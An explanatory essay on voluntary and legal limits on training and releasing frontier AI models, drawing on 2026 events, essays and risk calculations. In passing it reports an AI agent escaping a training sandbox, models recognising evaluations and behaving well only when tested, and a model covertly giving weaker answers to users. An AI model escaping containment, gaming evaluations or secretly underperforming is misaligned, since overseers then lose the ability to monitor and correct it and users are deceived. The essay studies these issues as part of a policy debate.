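# Voluntary restraint and legal limits in building highly capable AI

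## What is being limited, and who can stop it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Each company has to decide whether to train the next one, how soon, and who may use it. Voluntary restraint is a developer's decision not to train, use or release a system, or to delay doing so, when no law requires it. A legal limit is a binding rule that forbids or delays those acts or sets conditions on them, with a penalty for breaking it. In June 2026, the US government imposed a legal limit when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. In September, OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models.

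### From the budget to the release

Building a frontier model takes a series of decisions, and different people can stop the work at different stages. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a simplified sequence in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model has learned. Testing, internal use and release follow.

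An AI project needs money and chips before anything else. Executives draw up the budget and the board oversees them, so either can stop a project before it starts. A board can also replace the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave and the board took him back within a week. Investors can withhold capital, though lately they have supplied a lot of it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A chip maker can refuse an order and a cloud company can refuse to rent out its machines, but both make their money from these deals. The US government has more power at this stage because export law lets it decide which advanced chips may go abroad, although this does little to limit a company that trains its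 models in the United States.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It is also the stage whose results developers can least predict. Pachocki writes in the OpenAI post that nobody could tell beforehand at what level of predictive accuracy the recent abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear. The engineers who operate the computer can halt a run, and executives can order them to. Outsiders have few ways to stop one. No US agency licenses training runs, and a government that wanted to stop one would have to find authority in a law written for another purpose.

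The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use RL to train models to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Pachocki notes that such reasoning drastically raises capability without improving the model's score on the prediction task used in pretraining. A company that stopped pretraining but continued RL could therefore still produce a more capable model.

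Models also act during RL. Many of the tasks require software tools, which the model uses inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with such tools) escaped a training sandbox at OpenAI in September 2026, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models.

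Outsiders can take part in testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's staff in attacking the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outside testers can report a fault and embarrass a company that ignores it, but the company's executives still decide whether to release the model.

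A company can use a finished model internally before any customer does. Staff can use it to write code, run experiments and design its successor. Executives set the terms of this use, and the public may never learn of it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", during which its researchers will not use the model to improve future ones. No law requires this, so the company can shorten or drop the waiting period.

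A public authority has shown that it can act quickly to limit release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received an export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. By 9:59 pm, requests to them returned errors, according to the newsletter article *Grounded*.

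Anthropic understood the government's worry to be a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that judgement, but the government's letter gave no details to weigh against it. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

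Anthropic was able to shut the models down in an evening largely because customers reach them through the company's own service. If it had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no order could have recalled the copies.

### Stopping a release and stopping a training run

A company ordered not to release a model still has the model. The weights remain on its servers, where a thief could copy them, and staff not covered by the order can keep using the model. The September escape at OpenAI happened during training, so a rule about release would not have prevented it.

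An unreleased model can also matter, less visibly, through its use in research. Pachocki says in the OpenAI post that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. He thinks it conceivable that from 2027 AI systems will produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining. He argues by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's model began to resolve open problems in quick succession after one upgrade, and he sees no reason why deep learning research could not change as suddenly. He concedes that this research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. Still, if he is even partly right, a company could withhold every new model from sale and keep advancing by using each one to build the next. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement,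 AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

Preventing a training run avoids these dangers for that model, because there is nothing to steal or misuse. It does nothing about models that already exist, and it gives up whatever good the new model would have done.

Any call for a stop has to name the activity it covers. A pause is a stop to a stated activity, such as training above a given size, for a time or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models and use the time they gain to prevent harm. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".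 He rejects a general halt there. A short pause in one activity at one company is compatible with pacing and may be one way to do it.

Amodei gives three reasons against a general halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that this does not answer the main question, whether Amodei would accept a pause that binds everyone. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason to reject only a pause that binds one side. If Amodei would also reject a pause that binds everyone, his case depends mainly on his belief that developers can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in Amodei's essay.

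### Capability and controllability

Pacing makes sense only if a system's capability and controllability can grow at different rates. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks the system can carry out. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, monitor and stop it.

As a model becomes more capable, alignment audits can give its developers less reliable knowledge of it. These audits test whether a model behaves as intended. Auditors place the model in invented situations, watch what it does, and infer how it will behave in real use. The inference holds only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A more capable model is better at noticing that a situation is artificial, and it may behave well only while it detects a test. In the OpenAI post, Pachocki predicts that with the next generation of models, the main current forms of alignment auditing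 will degrade further and models will more often recognise when they are being evaluated.

That is a forecast, but NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders also say models have already become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Greater capability can also aid control, since a model that understands instructions better is, in that respect, easier to direct.

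### From a private decision to a legal ban

Restraint comes in five forms, which differ mainly in who can undo them. The loosest is a private decision. Lotz reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident or outside order forced it to. Anthropic told the public about the delay but didn't have to, and it could have changed its mind without breaking any promise.

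Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a document in which a company states which safeguards each capability requires. A company that departs from its framework damages its reputation, but it can also rewrite the framework.

An agreement between companies brings in rivals and partners who have made the same commitment. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic, while its models were under export control, began to develop a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for grading the severity of jailbreaks and responding to them. Agreeing on how to respond to misuse would require a company to give up far less than agreeing on what not to train.

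The state becomes involved when the law requires developers to disclose information or undergo an audit. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote one to comply and kept its own policy alongside it. Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A less suspicious reading is that lawyers draft narrowly when a document carries legal penalties. Either way, a disclosure duty governs what a company must write down and report, but the company still decides what to train.

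A licence requirement or a ban takes that decision away. Under a licence requirement, nobody may carry out the activity until an authority agrees. The June directive imposed such a requirement, which Lutnick's letter ended by stating that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Under a ban, no authority can grant permission. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently.

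Some cases fall between these forms. The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, after discussions with the US government, and that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models. Both companies consented, but the government had just shown that it could take a model off the market.

Discussions of restraint also tend to confuse a developer's choice to hold back, a limit that a developer designs into a model, and hardware that helps a government enforce a rule. Holding back determines whether a model exists and who can use it, while a designed-in limit determines what an existing model will do for a user. Fable 5 had several such limits, according to *Grounded*. Classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,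 and notified the user. When a request looked like work on building frontier models, Fable 5 deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. After developers protested, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the switch visible, but kept the restriction. A jailbreak could worry a government because in all these cases the ability remained in the model behind the filter, whereas a model that nobody has trained has no ability for a jailbreak to reach.

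Enforcement hardware acts on the computer. For example, a chip that can verify its own location helps officials find out whether buyers have obeyed an export rule. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's requests to lawmakers include a Chip Security bill. Such a device doesn't determine what the rule should be, and it restrains nobody if there is no rule.

The choice between voluntary and legal limits became a public issue on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published his second essay calling for federal legislation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people,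 and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit, so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Amodei would let the government block a model that it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams. Casar answered the same evening that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should pass a ban.

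## Is more capable AI bound to be built?

Proposals to slow, limit or ban AI development all assume that people can decide how capable AI becomes. Many people doubt this, because they expect that if one company or country holds back, another will soon build the same system. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems much more capable than today's are possible.
2. Building them pays, in money or in power.
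3. Many companies and governments can reach the point of building them.
4. No company or government can stop all the others.

Even if someone is bound to build more capable AI, who builds it and when are still open. A developer who holds back can therefore make a difference by delaying the system by two years, for example, or by leaving a more careful company in the lead, although people often argue that inevitability makes holding back pointless.

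### Does technology follow its own course?

Technological determinism usually combines the claim that technology shapes society with the claim that technology develops along its own path, whatever a society wants. A person can accept that steam engines transformed working life and still think that investors and governments decided where to build them. The argument that more capable AI is inevitable gets its appeal from the second claim.

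In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate form of this idea. He argued that the technology of production advances in a roughly fixed order, so that no society reaches the steam mill before the hand mill or nuclear power before electricity. Inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time, most inventions are only a small step beyond existing ones, and he thought many scientists could say in general terms what technology would do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed this order to what people know and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria devised a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

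A fixed order doesn't guarantee that the next step will happen. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and he thought that rewards and public policy influence where it advances. French and then English manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts, but the system didn't last in either country because it had too little support from the government or the market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner also thought that technology seems to run by itself in periods when markets and science drive rapid change and the public bodies that could guide it are still rudimentary. The United States in 2026, where no agency licenses training runs, fits that description fairly well.

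In *The social shaping of technology*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) collected work on factories, homes, reproduction and the military to show that social conditions affect technology at a fundamental level. They rejected the assumption that people can welcome or protest against technical change but cannot alter it much. They criticized, among others, a philosophical tradition that includes *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), a study of the fear of out-of-control technology as a theme in political thought. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* lists Winner's book among works that presuppose a determinist view of technical change, and lists MacKenzie and Wajcman among the critics who found that view at odds with the evidence.

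Evidence that societies shape technology suggests that they can change its direction, but it is harder to say whether they can permanently prevent a capability from being developed. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a well-known reason to doubt it, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argued that a government that moves funding from one field to another changes which capabilities come first, but general progress in instruments and understanding continues until the neglected technology takes only a tiny effort to develop.

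The condition is hard to avoid meeting, because a ban on AI alone would let other scientific research continue. The ban would have to hold even as faster chips and better neuroscience made AI easier to build. However, the conjecture sets no date, so it allows for a delay of several decades. Bostrom also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. A permanent ban aims at the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that a ban must fail is assuming the point in dispute.

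### Possible, and worth the money?

Nobody has proved that AI much more capable than today's is possible, but developers keep producing better models, and a sceptic would need a reason to expect progress to stop near the present level. Doubting that such AI is possible doesn't support the case for restraint, because limits would be unnecessary if nobody could build it.

The claim that such systems are profitable is less certain than current investment in AI suggests. In an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026), Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the economy very soon after 2023. He now thinks businesses need much longer, because they have to change their software, data access and compliance procedures before they can use a new model's capabilities. Anthropic's flotation shows that investors are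 paying for expected profits without waiting for businesses to make these changes. If those expectations fall, so will funding for the next model.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people overrate economic pressure in general. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody seriously tried to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939. No one was trying to hold penicillin back. The example shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years, but AI, unlike penicillin in those years, already has a great deal of money and talent behind it.

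Grace's stronger objection is that an AI system that would probably destroy the world when switched on is worthless to its owner as well as to everyone else. People might build it by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to build it. Her conclusion depends on builders knowing the danger. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush ahead whatever others do. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself in this essay. If he is right, the incentive to build depends on beliefs about safety, and a single developer who is confident that the system is safe and has enough chips could build it.

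### Who has the chips

Few developers currently have enough chips to build frontier AI. Carlsmith notes that frontier research, training and use all require large amounts of computing power from one specific supply chain. That chain depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the chips. The equipment is expensive and hard to replace. Developers also usually need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide.

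Developers of frontier models today depend on a few suppliers of capital, chips and electricity, which gives those suppliers the power to refuse. If any engineer could train such a model on a home computer, a government would have to watch millions of people to limit training. The suppliers have strong reasons to cooperate and nearly always do, but each new generation of models needs their agreement again. In this sense frontier progress is a series of decisions, even if most of the people making them never think of themselves as deciding whether AI should advance.

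Those decisions will matter less if developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in about 27 months (3.3 halvings), and a rival with a hundredth would take just under four and a half years (6.6 halvings).

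These dates are rough because the estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for each halving. The rival with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years to catch up. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress again. Either way, a fixed limit on computing power would grow weaker every year.

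Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, also increase the number of possible builders. SiliconANGLE reports that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release open-weight models. It adds that these models have matched the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but gives no measurements. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, while Anthropic has released none. A newcomer who downloads such a model avoids the cost of pretraining and can immediately begin further training or research.

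The newcomer still gets only what another developer has already built, and needs computing power to go beyond it. Cheap training and open weights therefore spread existing abilities faster than they create new ones. A few companies can advance the frontier now, and many more will be able to reach today's frontier in some years' time. In a passage that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, says that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to. He gives no calculation for this in that passage, but he and Carlsmith agree that if only the leaders refused to build such an AI, they would delay it for a limited time.

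### Can anyone stop the rest?

Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California, has made an elaborate case that rivals cannot stop one another. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, sets out five conditions under which sensible individual choices lead to a result that is bad for everyone:

- Many independent actors take part.
- Each has two options, and choosing the selfish one harms the others.
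- The selfish option pays better whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all held back.
- Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

He argues that AI development meets all five conditions, and that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were. One of his reasons is that newcomers can easily enter the field. The cost of a frontier data centre suggests otherwise, though entry may become easier as training gets cheaper. He also treats developers as choosing only between holding back and going ahead, when in practice they choose how large a model to train, when to start and who may use it. Grace and Carlsmith dispute the condition that going ahead is always the better choice, because developers whose own system might kill them can have good reason to wait if their rivals are waiting.

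Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses were not happening. Within a year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily paused training. Their decisions show that a leading developer can stop for a while, but neither decision bound any other company.

Any developer can refuse to build more capable AI, and would be wrong to say that competition leaves it no choice. But one company's restraint does not mean that all the others will follow. Carlsmith describes two kinds of restraint that a developer can exercise alone. It can "burn a lead", which means using its advantage over its rivals to do safety work, or it can drop out and fall behind. If it burns its lead, the size of that lead limits how much time it has for this work. If it drops out, the remaining developers go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

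Stopping everyone requires authority over those who don't agree, which a government has over the companies in its territory and a company lacks over its competitors. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that governments can restrain companies. States already make aircraft builders and nuclear operators show that their designs are safe, and he would make dangerous AI development illegal until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. He is much less hopeful about restraint between countries, because no world body has the powers of a national government and a state can hide research on algorithms more easily than a data centre. The premise that nobody can stop the others is therefore true of companies, false of a determined government dealing with companies at home, and unsettled between rival states.

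Grace thinks people overestimate how hard restraint is because they imagine it needs a treaty signed by every country. Scientists in many countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make their countries more competitive. As far as she knows, those countries never explicitly agreed to hold back. Public disapproval and similar national laws were enough. Her comparison is weaker if a single AI project could undo everyone else's restraint, which a laboratory that edits a few embryos does not do.

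### The case for slowing down, and the replies

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people who feared extinction from AI mostly worked on making advanced AI safe, and they dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She thought they were applying a double standard, since they would work for decades on an extremely difficult technical problem but gave up on a political one at the first obstacle. She also noticed a habit of treating every force as either zero or unlimited, which made a temporary delay seem worthless. A year's delay gives researchers another year of work, during which public opinion or relations between governments may change. Grace held these views tentatively, and her first guess about slowing some AI research was only "probably".

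The most serious reply Grace collects comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that pressure to slow down works best on developers who already care about safety and on companies in the United States, so someone more reckless could end up building the first dangerous system. Grace answers that a careful developer gains little by finishing first if it doesn't yet know how to make the system safe. It may do more good by working on safety research that its rivals can also use. Her answer is persuasive if careful developers are far from a solution, but weak if they are close to one or if their rivals would ignore the research.

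Another reply is that delay is valuable but should be saved for later. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, and a developer that can delay for only a few months might do best to use that time just before the most dangerous step. Grace finds this plausible and knows of no analysis that settles it.

Carlsmith points out that safety work takes time. Some people accept that there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only if it slows AI down, but still oppose any slowdown. In those cases, he says, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He also tries to estimate how much delay is worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would put an end to such deaths, a year's delay gives each living person, on average, an extra 0.75% chance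 of dying before it arrives. The delay is worth it to them if a year of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, a much smaller gain in safety would justify waiting, because Carlsmith puts the yearly risk from other disasters at about 0.1%.

Bostrom made a similar calculation for people now alive, which Carlsmith discusses, and concluded that delays of more than a few years generally don't benefit them. He assumes an average yearly risk of death of 2.5%, so safety research has to achieve more than three times as much in a year. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and objects to leaving out future generations. Both calculations depend on how quickly research reduces the danger. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of a percentage point a year would be easy to achieve at first,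 but he has no measurement to support this.

The best objections to Carlsmith concern what it would take to make a slowdown work, and he raises most of them himself. A country that enforced restraint on the whole world would need enormous power, which it might abuse or keep. Democracies that slowed down could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Altman, who has a related worry, told his interviewer that people frightened by the risks may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and that a few companies or people could end up in control of AI as a result. Stricter rules would constrain Altman's company, but the worry doesn't depend on his motives, and Carlsmith shares much of it. Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition of countries could control computing power well enough to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could hold for decades.

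### Deciding before the effects are clear

If restraint is easiest while chips are scarce and developers are few, there is a case for acting early, though that is also when people know least about what they are restraining. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

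AI developers face the same difficulty, as Pachocki's remark about unforeseen abilities shows. A law written before those abilities appeared would have had to guess at them. But with each year that governments wait, training gets cheaper and more open-weight models circulate. The slow adoption that surprised Altman gives governments some extra time, because a restriction will disrupt businesses less if they have not yet reorganised their work around AI.

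Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. Carlsmith similarly recommends "building the brakes", by which he means giving governments and companies the ability to stop dangerous development before they know whether they will need to. A register of large data centres, for example, would stop no one from training a model, and a government could abolish it if the danger proved small. Without one, a government would have to start looking for the data centres during an emergency.

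Grace adds that regulators need less knowledge to slow a field than to steer it well, since even badly designed rules tend to cause delay. That is true, but such rules also delay useful and harmless applications, and they provide no basis for deciding when to lift them. Carlsmith wants restraint to work in stages, with developers allowed to proceed once they have shown that the next step is safe enough. Somebody then has to judge, before each new model, what evidence of safety is sufficient.

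## Can technical evidence decide whether a model should be trained?

Tests can show what a model can do and how often a safeguard fails, but not how much risk is acceptable, who may impose that risk on other people, or what the benefit is worth. Two engineers can therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether to train its successor, for example if only one of them thinks a possible cure for cancer justifies a small chance of catastrophe.

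### What testers can measure

Testers can count how many hacking tasks a model completes and how often a safeguard fails under repeated attack. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the testers can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, because a safeguard with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would withstand all 3,000 attacks only about 5% of the time. This result applies only to the kinds of attack they tried.

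Even an exact failure rate doesn't settle whether a model should be trained. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 dangerous requests and users make a million such requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if each failure produces an offensive joke, but not if each one produces instructions for a weapon.

The chance that a training run will lead to disaster is hard to estimate, because nobody can repeat the run thousands of times and count the disasters, and the developer has to decide whether to train the model before it exists. Forecasters therefore combine tests of earlier models with their own judgement, and their estimates deserve some caution.

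Any estimate of risk also depends on how people will behave. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, an estimate of risk is partly a forecast of whether a company will keep an expensive safeguard in place, which no test of the model can reveal. People would also still have to decide whether a very small risk is acceptable.

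### A company's risk and society's risk

In this invented example, a company expects a training run to bring it $20 billion. The run carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost society $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The company can lose at most $1 trillion of that, because that is all it is worth. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

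- Company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- Society: 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

The company expects a net gain of $19 billion, so it has a financial reason to train the model. Society loses unless the total benefit of the run, including gains to customers and the company, exceeds $100 billion. Both calculations use the same 0.1%, but they give different answers because the company counts only a hundredth of the damage.

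Now suppose that the wider benefit is $50 billion, and vary the chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Does the company gain? | Does society gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 billion | Yes | No |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion | Yes | No |
| 3% | $30 billion | $3 trillion | No | No |

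The run is worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster is below 0.05%, and for the company only if it is below 2%. Evidence that the chance is below 0.05% or above 2% would therefore lead both to the same decision. Between those figures, a company that considers only its own profit will go ahead, however precisely it has measured the risk. The size of the benefit matters as much as the risk. Society's limit would rise to 0.5% if the run were worth $500 billion to it, and a safety test cannot show which benefit figure is right.

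Risks also add up across companies. If five companies each carry out ten such runs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%, even though each company could truthfully report that every run was 99.9% safe. Someone has to set a limit on the total risk, and no single developer can do that.

Expected losses leave out some things that people care about. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 billion, but society could recover from the certain loss and might not recover from the disaster. The calculation would also give the same result if shareholders received all the benefit and people in countries without an AI company suffered all the harm. Executives can care about more than profit, and a disaster on this scale might kill them too. OpenAI reports that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". The company in the example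 could make the same choice, but it would be giving up money to protect people who have no say in its decision.

### OpenAI's question for society

In the OpenAI statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore favor limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow.

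People might lose control of aligned AI systems even if the systems never disobey. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives only its author's views, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers only slow this company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop supervising the systems. If competition pushes every company the same way, people will lose control of the economy through a series of sensible business decisions. Better alignment would not necessarily prevent this, because the systems would be doing what their owners asked.

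Altman and Brockman conclude that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The standards they want developers to agree on would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor its models.

The two parts of the proposal are compatible if the companies' standards are temporary. In a post that NDTV Profit printed in full, Altman wrote that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term, but that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. Developers know most about monitoring their own models, so it makes sense for them to begin the technical work. The statement does not rule out a later law.

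However, developers who set a threshold provisionally answer the question that Altman and Brockman want society to decide. If developers agree that a certain level of capability is acceptable, they can build models up to that level before anyone else has voted on it. Altman and Brockman admit that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but they don't name a legislature, regulator or court to exercise it. Even if companies agree to accept a risk, their agreement doesn't show that the people exposed to the risk accept it too.

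OpenAI took a similar position in its May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, writing that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It admitted then that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this, and the 2026 statement does not include one either. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, also from 2026, contains the principle that no one company or oligopoly should control "the basic architecture of human society". If a few developers decided how intelligent AI may become, they would have a good deal of that control.

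For now, each company decides for itself whether to train a model. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance in September that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems, but those people are OpenAI's own. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the judgment to Anthropic. He made this promise in an essay calling for legislation, however, so he does not propose relying on it alone.

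### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, had proposed a stricter rule. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, of which the campaign group Ekō had gathered 5,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as varied as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

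The two conditions separate the scientific question from the political one. Even if scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people feared for their jobs or their freedom. The prohibition would also stay in place if the public wanted superintelligence but scientists remained divided. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well but leaves out the second, under which a safe system could remain illegal.

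The first condition is also only partly scientific. Scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they can. To judge that, they would need to predict how companies behave under pressure and how well governments enforce rules, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of either.

Legislators would have to fill several gaps to turn the Statement into law. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which countries' publics would have to give their support, or whether they would do so through a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement requires only "most" of them. A system that outperformed humans at everything except a few kinds of creative work might therefore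 be banned under the announcement's definition but not under the preamble's.

The Statement and OpenAI's proposal both make progress depend on safety and on what society wants. But OpenAI would let developers continue up to each threshold while society decides, whereas the Statement would bar anyone from building superintelligence until the public had agreed to it. Choosing between them is a value judgement, because it means choosing who would bear the harm from delay or error while the evidence is incomplete.

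### What Americans have told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

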